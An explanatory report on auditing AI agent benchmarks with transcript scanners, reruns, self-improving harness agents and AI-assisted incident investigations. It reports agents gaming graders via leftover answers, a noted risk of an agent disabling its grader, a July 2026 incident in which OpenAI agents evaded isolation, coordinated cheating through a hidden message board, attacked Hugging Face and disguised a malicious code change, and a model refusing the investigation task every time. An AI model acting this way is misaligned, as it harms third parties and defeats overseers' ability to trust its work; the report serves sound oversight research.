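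Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes much more work than reading 120 transcripts. The team calculated that an evaluator needs about 100 confirmed examples of a flaw for a usable estimate. That means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10 percent have the flaw, or more than 3,000 if only 3 percent do. Oversampling flagged transcripts reduces the work, but the team still didn't reach 100 confirmed examples for any of the four flaws.

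### What transcripts add to the benchmark's files

An evaluator can find many benchmark flaws without transcripts by checking whether a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment agree. BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, uses a language model to do this. They tried it on the 102 data analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench and reported 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In another task, agents had to give drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looked for the drugs' names.

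BenchGuard can also take in an agent's program, its result and the evaluation log. The table shows how many known defects each model identified exactly, with and without this kind of evidence. For BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, the models received only short summaries of the agents' runs.

| Model | ScienceAgentBench, files only | With agents' programs and logs | BIXBench, files only | With run summaries |
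|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 | 11 of 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

On ScienceAgentBench, four of the five models found more defects when given the agents' work, and none found fewer. The extra text raised the cost of auditing all 102 tasks with all five models from $23 to $28. On BIXBench, two models improved and two got worse. Tu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how informative the record is. This is plausible because a program shows exactly how an agent interpreted the instructions, while a summary may not. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, and a gain of one defect out of 12 could be chance.

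The 12 defects are also a favourable test for BenchGuard, because its own audits found them. If those audits already used the agents' programs, the comparison favours including the programs. The 24 BIXBench issues are a fairer test because experts had revised the tasks independently.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their auditor, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, inspects the files for each task and reports problems with the instructions, the environment or the grading. They ran it on eight benchmarks, both with and without recorded runs and test output. The share of tasks it flagged for major problems was 8.5 percentage points higher with this extra material. Without it, the auditor caught, on average, only about half of the major problems it found with it.

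Some of that gap may be chance, because two audits of the same kind would also disagree about some tasks. But certain problems show up only in a run. For example, the files may look fine even though a website the task depends on has since changed, or the agent has found answers left over in its environment.

An auditor that can see that an agent failed a task might be more likely to flag that task. Wang and colleagues checked for this by separating the tasks that agents passed from those they failed. On most of the benchmarks, the auditor also flagged a fair number of passed tasks, sometimes more than it did without the recordings. Knowing about failures therefore can't explain all of the extra findings, though it may explain some.

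The auditor's effect on scores is less informative about its accuracy. Dropping the tasks it flagged raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent, but as with τ-Bench Airline, the rise doesn't show that those tasks were broken.

Reading the files first still makes sense because it costs about $0.60 per task and requires no runs. Recorded runs are most valuable for finding problems with the environment and loopholes that nobody thought of until an agent used them.

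### Whether human labels are a sound standard

All the measurements of scanners against human labels treat those labels as correct. But people also miss things in long transcripts, and the effect on the results depends on what they miss.

If a scanner finds a real flaw that the reviewer overlooks, the finding counts as a false alarm, which makes the measured precision too low. This probably happened in the BIXBench comparison. One task asks for all significantly affected genes, but the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revisions didn't address it, so the finding counted as a mismatch. Tu and colleagues consider it a likely inconsistency, not a confirmed defect.

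If human reviewers and a scanner miss the same flaws, which is most likely when the flaws are subtle, the scanner looks better than it is. Suppose 100 transcripts are flawed and the scanner flags 70 of them. Reviewers recognise 80 of the 100 as flawed, including 65 that the scanner flagged. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the scanner's sensitivity is 65 out of 80, or 81 percent, but its true sensitivity is 70 percent.

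In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, reviewers of the test set could see the scanners' output, against the advice of Dubois and colleagues (Magda Dubois worked on both papers). A reviewer who reads a confident explanation before the transcript may well be inclined to agree with it. On the development set, reviewers worked without the scanners, and six of the eight F1 scores were lower there, even though the team had tuned the prompts on those transcripts. One would expect this if the output swayed the test-set reviewers, but some of the differences are tiny, and the two sets came from partly different benchmarks.

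Hiding the scanners' output also has a drawback, because reviewers said some flaws were difficult or impossible to find without it. A reviewer could instead label each transcript blind, then read the scanner's explanation and revise the label if the explanation is convincing. Keeping both labels would show how often reviewers miss something and how often the explanation changes their minds.

Sometimes the correct grade is unclear. The reviewers often reasonably disagreed about whether something was a flaw, and they settled ambiguous cases by discussion. They usually gave these cases a 1, while the scanners often graded them higher. With the cutoff at 2, a transcript that a person graded 1 and a scanner graded 2 counts as a false alarm, just like one that the person graded 0 and the scanner graded 3. Some of the low precision therefore comes from the scanners applying the rubric more strictly,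 not from misunderstanding the transcript.

Repairs by a benchmark's maintainers are a more independent standard because they are meant to fix the benchmark, not to grade a scanner. Wang and colleagues identified 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed to fix. Their auditor found 14 of them exactly and three in part from recorded runs. It missed leftover files that let agents cheat on a task about repairing a git repository.

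Maintainers miss problems too. The auditor's precision would be 58 percent if the proposed repairs were a complete list of the problems. But it also reported 11 problems in seven tasks that the repairs didn't touch, and the team checked these by hand and found that eight were real.

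## Experiments that start from a finding in the logs

Even if a scanner labels every run correctly, the labels only show which behaviors and outcomes occur together. Suppose agents that edit a file before reading it fail more often than agents that read it first. Editing too early may cause the failures, or agents may edit too early when a task confuses them and they would fail it anyway. A pattern like this suggests a hypothesis, and to test it, an evaluator has to change something, such as the instructions or the installed software, run the agents again and compare the results.

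### How hard tasks can create a pattern

The risk ratio measures how strongly a behavior is linked to failure:

risk ratio = (failed runs with the behavior / all runs with it) / (failed runs without the behavior / all runs without it)

A ratio of 1 means that both groups fail equally often, and a ratio of 2 means that runs with the behavior fail twice as often. In this invented example, agents make 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones:

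| Tasks | Runs with the behavior | Passed | Runs without it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 90 | 25 (28%) | 110 | 85 (77%) |

Overall, agents pass 28 percent of the runs with the behavior and 77 percent of the runs without it. The failure rates are 72 and 23 percent, so the risk ratio is about 3.2. The behavior has no effect on the result, but it occurs mostly on hard tasks. Agents pass 90 percent of their runs on easy tasks and 20 percent on hard tasks, with or without the behavior, so the risk ratio is 1 for each kind of task. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the behavior and the result, and an analyst who ignored it might well report the behavior as a main cause of failure.

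An analyst who has repeated runs can remove this confounder by comparing only runs of the same task, but those runs can still differ in other ways. For example, an agent may misread an error message early on, and the misreading may cause both the behavior and the failure. Failing can also make the behavior more likely. An agent that can't solve a task often keeps trying until it reaches a limit, so a failed run has more steps in which something like a broken tool call can occur.

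In an experiment, the evaluator decides which runs get the change. If both groups of runs use the same tasks, model and settings, a difference in their results can't be due to task difficulty, though it could still be due to chance.

Rerunning only the failed tasks can also mislead. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50 of them the first time. If the evaluator installs a useless tool and reruns only those 50, the agent will pass about 25, and the tool will seem to have helped. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning all 100 tasks, or by rerunning the 50 both with and without the tool.

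### A comparison without a rerun

Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold. According to *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49 percent of its runs, compared with 29 percent for GPT-5 Codex. There was no mention of a time limit in the system prompt. The profile attributes the drop to time-outs rather than performance.

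The numbers are compatible with this. Assuming that timed-out runs count as failures, the additional time-outs would account for the whole gap if a third of those runs would have succeeded with more time. But agents also run out of time because they are stuck. If GPT-5.1 Codex times out more often because it gets stuck more often, extra time may not help it much.

Transcripts recorded under the same time limit can't show whether time-outs caused the gap between the two models, but two reruns would show more. The first would give both models twice as much time. If the gap closes, time-outs were probably the reason, but if both models gain equally, they were not. The second would keep the limit and state it in the prompt, to test whether GPT-5.1 Codex can work faster when told about the limit. A customer with a fixed deadline would care more about the second result. The benchmark's maintainers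 plan to tune the time limits in the next major release after Terminal-Bench 3.0.

A plausible explanation can fail such a test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) considers whether a limited token budget had held back the agents in its comparison of scaffolds. A transcript that stops at the limit doesn't show what the agent would have done with more tokens, so the researcher raised the budget fourfold to 32 million tokens and repeated the measurement. The estimated time horizon barely changed, so the budget probably wasn't the main cause. Other possible explanations remained, including API time-outs and agents giving up early.

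### Repairing a fault and running again

In March 2025, Meng and colleagues used Docent to look for faults in InterCode, a benchmark in which agents solve hacking puzzles. The transcripts showed agents calling software packages that the evaluators had not installed. The team added the packages and reran the tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6 to 78 percent.

The rerun is much better evidence than a count of error messages. Many agents recover from a missing program, so the number of affected runs is a poor guide to how many of them would otherwise have passed. The rerun gives a direct estimate that the new packages eliminated about 30 percent of the failures. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs before the repair and 100 after, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be chance, while with 1,000 of each it almost certainly would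 not be.

Kirgis and colleagues write that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by over 10 percent, and they cite this experiment among others. The InterCode score rose by 9.4 percentage points, so its improvement exceeds 10 percent only when measured relative to the original score, where it is about 14 percent.

The purpose of the test determines whether the higher score is the better one. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be as a hacker should install the packages, because a real attacker would. On a benchmark like CORE-Bench, setting up the software is part of the task, so installing the packages for the model would remove some of what the benchmark measures.

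In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a language model judge to find faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, then fixed them. They compared the scores of 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The recalculation for τ-Bench Airline only dropped the faulty tasks, so it could not show how agents would do on repaired ones.

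A rerun after 28 repairs doesn't show how much each type of repair contributed. A repair can also make a task easier than its designers intended, for example if a clearer instruction gives away part of the solution. That would raise the score too, so someone still has to read the new instructions and preferably a few of the new transcripts.

### Varying the instructions on purpose

Evaluators can also plan several versions of a scaffold in advance and use the logs to see how each one changes what agents do. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did this with the plans that many scaffolds give to coding agents. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They analysed 16,991 runs by four models, all using the scaffold SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. There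 were eight conditions:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without the reproduction phase
- the standard plan without the validation phase
- the standard plan with additional regression tests, which check that existing features still work
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the standard plan with patching before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

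A program assigned each action in a transcript to a phase and scored how closely the run followed the plan. The score is the cube root of the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how many of the planned phases occur, how many first occur in the right order, and how well the agent avoids phases outside the plan. In one run, the agent wrote a test at step 1, looked for the relevant code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four planned phases occur, but only three are in the right order. If the run had no phases outside the plan, it would score ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1), or 0.91.

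The table shows the average compliance on SWE-bench Verified when agents had the standard plan.

| Model | Tasks solved | Compliance, solved | Compliance, unsolved | Hard tasks, solved | Hard tasks, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

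Compliance with the plan differs by at most 0.04 between solved and unsolved tasks, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed. An analyst who had only these logs might conclude that the plan hardly matters. On hard tasks, the difference is large for two of the models and almost zero for the others.

But when the team removed the plan, agents solved fewer tasks. Removing a single phase also lowered success, even when agents usually skipped that phase. An analyst who saw in the logs that agents ignored an instruction would probably have suggested deleting it. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and adding sensible phases early on could also make them worse. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success.

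The team controlled what the agents read, but the agents still decided whether to follow it. The experiment therefore shows that giving agents the standard plan helps. Liu and colleagues also conclude that following the plan helps every agent, which the averages for GPT-5 mini don't support. The reminders come closest to testing this claim, because they raised both compliance and success. But a reminder might help in another way, for instance by interrupting an agent that keeps repeating the same steps.

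The team repeated experiments to check whether random variation explained the findings. Its explanations of why agents deviate from plans, such as habits from training or earlier exposure to the benchmark, are more speculative because the experiments didn't vary either factor.

### Agents that choose the next experiment

In all of these cases, people decided what to change. Several systems from 2026 leave that decision to a coding agent, which reads the stored logs, edits the scaffold, gets the results of a new evaluation and repeats the process. Researchers working on these systems usually call the scaffold a harness.

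*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the coding agent. The agent has a folder containing the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier version of the scaffold. A single evaluation can add up to 10 million tokens to this folder, far more than the agent can read at once, so it looks through the files with ordinary command-line tools. A typical search for a better scaffold tries about 60 versions over 20 rounds. In one search on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40 percent of these were transcripts and 41 percent were code.

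The agent's notes from that search include a good example of reasoning about confounders. The original scaffold scored 64.4 percent. In the first round, the agent removed stray markers from the terminal output, added a way to break out of loops and rewrote the prompt, and the score fell to 58.9 percent. In the second, it kept the new prompt but changed how the scaffold confirms that a task is finished, and the score was 57.8 percent. The agent noticed that both versions used the new prompt, which told agents to clean up after themselves, and suspected that they were deleting files they still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the fixes for markers and loops, and the score rose to 63.3 percent.

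The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak. The four scores match 58, 53, 52 and 57 passes out of 90. If each version had 90 runs, differences of five or six passes could easily be due to chance. The agent also had notes from an earlier search that pointed to the same problem with cleaning up, but the version it wrote to isolate that problem crashed before the evaluation.

Three more attempted repairs made the scaffold worse. In round seven the agent tried a less risky change. It left the existing code alone and added a summary of the computer's installed languages, tools and files to the first prompt. This was the best version the search produced. In the final evaluation it scored 76.4 percent with Opus 4.6, against 74.7 percent for the original scaffold, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89.

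In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) require the agent to record, for each edit, the evidence from the logs, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects the edit to fix and the tasks the edit might break. These hypotheses are checked against the next round of runs, and the system can undo edits that didn't work.

| Prediction | Share that came true | Share of actual changes it had predicted | Same two figures for random guesses |
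|---|---|---|---|
| Task will improve | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| Task will get worse | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

The agent was about five times as good as chance at predicting which tasks would improve, so it had learned something from the logs. It was only about twice as good as chance at predicting which tasks would get worse, and it missed almost nine in ten of those. An agent that reads failed runs to find a fix may not look closely enough at what the successful runs depend on.

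A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the edit was responsible, because the agent can make several edits in one round and some tasks switch between passing and failing by chance. When the team later added parts of the finished scaffold to the original one at a time, the new system prompt lowered the score from 69.7 to 67.4 percent, while the new long-term memory raised it to 75.3 percent. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware (code that controls the agent's loop) add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold, which also includes the new prompt, gained only 7.3 points, reaching 77.0 percent.

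### Full logs, summaries or scores

If an agent can improve a scaffold just as well from scores alone, there is little reason to store and search transcripts for this purpose. Lee and colleagues tested whether it can, using text classification problems. The agent could always read the code of earlier versions. In one condition it otherwise had only their scores, in another it also had summaries written by a language model, and in the third it had the full transcripts. *MoMHa* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that balance accuracy, safety and token use, reports a similar comparison. The figures are accuracy in percent.

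| Feedback | Lee and colleagues, median version | Lee and colleagues, best version | *MoMHa*, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full transcripts | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

With full transcripts, even the median version beat the best version from either other condition. Summaries added almost nothing or did harm. *MoMHa* suggests that a summary doesn't show which of several model calls went wrong, so the agent rewrites too much instead of repairing one step. Clusters of summaries have the same weakness.

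The two sets of results are so similar that they may not be independent. The versions within a search also build on earlier ones, so 40 versions are closer to one observation than to 40. One lucky idea early in a search can raise the median of all later versions.

Later work suggests that the advantage of full logs is less general. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve prompts with and without tools for inspecting transcripts and individual results. With GPT-5 as the agent, the version without these tools remained competitive on well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on specialised business tasks. The team's explanation is that GPT-5 learned about the public benchmarks in training and can predict what a good prompt needs. If so, experiments on well-known benchmarks will tend to underestimate the value of logs for a company with unusual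 tasks.

Other comparisons changed different parts of the feedback. In *JET* (2026), adding an automated judge's written diagnoses to its scores raised the average result on new tasks from 0.661 to 0.687, a far smaller gain than in the classification test. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) found that summaries modestly helped strong models write code for graphics chips, but making an explicit plan before each change helped more.

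How the agent accesses the transcripts may also matter. *AT-AT* (2026), which presents a system that rewrites an agent's tools, found past transcripts useful. Results were substantially worse on airline and telecom tasks when a single model call with shortened transcripts replaced the system's coding agent. That test changed two things at once, since the single call also couldn't search files or try out its code.

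An agent with full transcripts may also overfit, adapting its prompts too closely to particular examples. To reduce this risk, Li, Liu and colleagues (*The Optimizer Is the Agent*, 2026) give their agent full transcripts from the training examples but only the average score from a separate validation set.

### Whether the improvements carry over

Both Terminal-Bench searches used the same 89 tasks to improve the scaffold and to compute its final score. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. But a scaffold can overfit to a benchmark without containing copied text, for example through a time limit that happens to suit those tasks.

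Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the two. They ran a version of the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten more to select the best scaffold and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and selected scaffolds both scored 63.2 percent, averaged over three models.

They also compared the method with trying each task five times and letting the model choose its best attempt. With equal budgets and no access to the benchmark's tests, repeated attempts scored 72.3 percent on the full benchmark, while the evolved scaffold scored 67.4 percent, slightly below the original scaffold's 68.2 percent. This comparison slightly disadvantages the evolved scaffold, because a user would pay to develop it once but would pay for extra attempts on every new task. That saving matters only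 if the scaffold does better on new tasks.

The critique used a weaker version of the method, with five rounds instead of ten, one run per task instead of at least two, and no initial search for outside ideas. But the original results on new tasks are not much better. On SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues' evolved scaffold solved two more of the 500 tasks than the original scaffold (75.6 percent against 75.2 percent), although it used 12 percent fewer tokens. Results on other kinds of tasks have been better. Lee and colleagues' text classification scaffold averaged 73.1 percent on nine new datasets, against 70.2 percent for the best existing method they tested, and their mathematics scaffold raised the average score of five models on 200 new problems by 4.7 points.

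A rerun may also show no improvement even when the diagnosis is right. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to write useful changes from its ability to benefit from them. An agent may correctly identify a missing tool and build it, but the model under test may not use it.

The method did much better on long games, where there is more to learn from each attempt. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules agents have to discover, Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own scaffold (their memory, tools and instructions) while they played. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Each scaffold only had to work for one game, so the results don't show that the changes would help elsewhere.

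### What people still did

The loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering* ran unattended for ten rounds in about 32 hours. People had already chosen the benchmark, the starting scaffold and the measure of success, and had given the agent read-only access to the run records, the grader and the model settings. Without that restriction, the agent could have raised its score by switching off the grader or choosing a stronger model.

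In *Meta-Harness*, the agent chose each change, and people decided what would count as an improvement. People also wrote the agent's instructions for inspecting earlier versions, specified which files it could change, and selected the tasks for each search. They withheld the final test results for classification and mathematics from the agent. To guard against leaked answers, they removed duplicates of the test problems from the collection of solved mathematics problems that the scaffold could consult, and looked through some of what the scaffold retrieved.

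## Incident investigations that relied on AI analysts

Evaluators can test whether a missing tool made an agent fail by installing the tool and running the agent again. Investigators often can't rerun an agent after an incident, so they have to work with whatever records exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They used a different OpenAI model to read stored transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

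### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be unsolvable as intended. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages and used it to work on ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's grader worked.

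Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided for free. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July and allowed the company to remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editing.

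According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough independent investigation needs access to the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. Wijk and colleagues eventually had nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length. They did not have access to the main model or the training data, so they could describe what the agents did and wrote, but not how training had produced that behaviour.

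The agents' message board contained 1.2 million entries, but that count overstates how much they communicated. Agents sent files by cutting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posting each piece as a separate entry. Pieces of about 6,000 files made up 87 percent of the entries. The investigators counted about 63,000 other messages.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were the larger problem. Each contained the agent's full reasoning, and many were several million tokens long. Even at an average of 2 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish them.

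The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It ran 12 scans of the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. The analysis agents often managed sub-agents, which could have sub-agents of their own. The investigators read the reports, many of the messages, and selected passages of the transcripts.

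By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the team's limit to 400 million tokens per minute, enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to read 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. The main constraint was the time of the three people who had to decide what to believe.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that contributed in other ways. The message board provided an independent check on whether any transcripts were missing, because a complete set should contain the step in which each message's author wrote it.

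The team drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and found that 15 were about the attack. An analysis agent then searched the transcripts to identify who wrote those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages, and the investigators ran it again after receiving a larger set of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Who searched | Messages | Author found |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 285 | Wijk and colleagues | 15 about the attack | 3 |
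| about 285 | OpenAI, in more detail | the same 15 | 6 |
| about 285 | OpenAI | about 300 about the attack | 25% |
| about 1,300 | Wijk and colleagues | 100 on any subject | 99 |

The first set probably contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every run that mentioned the message board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This simple text search worked far better than the search for signs of intrusion because it didn't depend on anyone's idea of what the attack looked like.

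In the final check, the analysis agent found the exact step that produced 93 of the 100 messages and a likely author for six more. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so the team may have counted one message twice.) Most of the missing steps were lost because transcripts ended too early or because resets returned an agent's computer to an earlier state and deleted its recent activity from the transcript. The team concludes that its transcripts include the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the messages and cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to support the first figure, since a result of 99 is compatible with a true share of just under 95 percent, but it clearly shows that the final set of transcripts was much more complete than the first.

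The two searches for the same 15 messages also show that an AI-run search can miss a lot. OpenAI found twice as many authors as the other search did in the same transcripts, so a failed search is weak evidence that a transcript is missing. For the final check, the team told the agent to try other methods whenever a search failed.

Tracing messages has its own limitations. An agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one, and an agent that only read the board can't appear at all. The check also covers only the main board, although agents communicated in several other places, including outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI estimates that at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store were on the main board. The team found this estimate plausible but didn't examine it carefully.

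Other investigators can use the same idea if they have a second record of the same events. For example, they could compare transcripts with the provider's bills for model calls, or with the access logs of a server the agents used.

### Reconstructing the missing times

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate timestamps for the beginning and end of a run but none for the steps in between. The company said it couldn't recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators couldn't establish which of several hundred agents had been the first to do something.

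Agents often saw the time while working, for instance when they checked the computer's date or received a dated reply from a web server. An analysis agent wrote a script to collect these times, and the team estimated when the other steps happened by spacing them evenly in between. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 20 steps later at 10:10, this method allows 30 seconds per step and places the tenth step at 10:05. But if the second step was a program that ran for eight minutes, the tenth step actually happened at about 10:09.

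To test the method, the team hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90 percent were within about a minute, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. The known times also tend to come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 steps. The ten times the script had collected were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

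This is accurate enough for graphing the agents' activity by the hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first or whether one copied the other. One act of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and the team suspects that a time was wrong, a transcript was out of order or a label was false. A harness that records the time of every event, as Inspect does, would have spared the investigators this work.

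### Errors by the analysis agents

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied heavily on AI. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying. In the report, Wijk and colleagues write that a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

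Some of the errors were ordinary. An analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that they missed other errors.

The team couldn't check everything because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and buried the most important findings. Short transcript excerpts rarely helped because they made little sense to a reader who didn't know what the agent had done before. For three of the 12 scans, the team had no time to read or use much of the analysis.

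GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a private project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent running the same model to review the case, it erred further, suggesting that the account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The team worries that this tendency made the agents in its report look more honest, and perhaps more impressive, than they were.

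GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents involved. The rest came from the deactivated model. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also suspect that reading about agents helping one another to cheat could make a model more inclined to do the same.

Investigators could reduce these last two risks by having another developer's model read some of the transcripts, if the company agreed to share them. They could also add a few transcripts with known deception and check whether the analysis agents report it, as evaluators do when they plant flaws to test a scanner.

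These limits affect some findings more than others. The count of agents on the message board comes mostly from simple text searches, and Hugging Face published its own account of what happened on its servers. Claims that something rarely happened are weaker. One scan for agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating returned ten cases. Between three and six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The investigators could easily check ten cases, but they had no practical way to look for cases the scan had missed.

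### A test of AI investigators

In September 2026, *How good are slop-vestigators?* introduced a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can investigate an incident from its records. It uses a different incident. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how four outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public websites while working on web research tasks. The researchers published their findings along with the records of one of the sites, a little-known German programming wiki.

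The benchmark's developers took 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have reached from the records. They removed the researchers' own annotations, restored some web addresses that the public files lacked, and replaced redacted names with invented ones. Twelve models then had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to work out what had happened and write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words. Each model made three attempts per time limit, without web access or sub-agents.

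Claude Fable 5.1 graded how well each AI report covered each of the 38 findings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers converted a grade of s to max(2s − 1, 0), so a grade of 0.5 or below becomes 0 and a grade of 0.8 becomes 0.6. Coverage makes up 70 percent of the final score. The other 30 percent depends on how well the summary at the top of the report conveys the story.

| Model | Average score |
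|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

The top result of 51 percent is a combined score for coverage and the summary, though the developers describe it as the share of findings covered. A report with 45 percent coverage and 65 percent for its summary would also score 51 percent. With three attempts per time limit, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. Safeguards switched all three of Opus 5's two-hour attempts to Opus 4.8, so the top result is partly Opus 4.8's. The developers left Fable 5.1 out of the ranking because it refused the task every time, though it agreed to grade the other models.

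The grader seems reasonably good. On one report, it came within 0.1 of the developers' own grades for 26 of 30 findings, but the developers had seen its grades and changed some of their own. A fairer check used the summaries of 36 reports, which people graded before the grader did. Where they clearly preferred one summary to another, the grader agreed 91 percent of the time. But coverage only measures agreement with the human report. It doesn't count true findings that the researchers missed, or penalize false claims unless they spoil the summary.

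More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 percent after 10 minutes, 38.8 percent after 30 minutes and 48.6 percent after two hours, so it might well have done better with a whole day. But GPT-6 Astra did worse in two hours than in 30 minutes. Part of its trouble was choosing what to include. When the developers asked for a longer, 5,000-word report, its coverage rose by six percentage points, twice as much as any other model's. Wijk and colleagues had a similar complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol.

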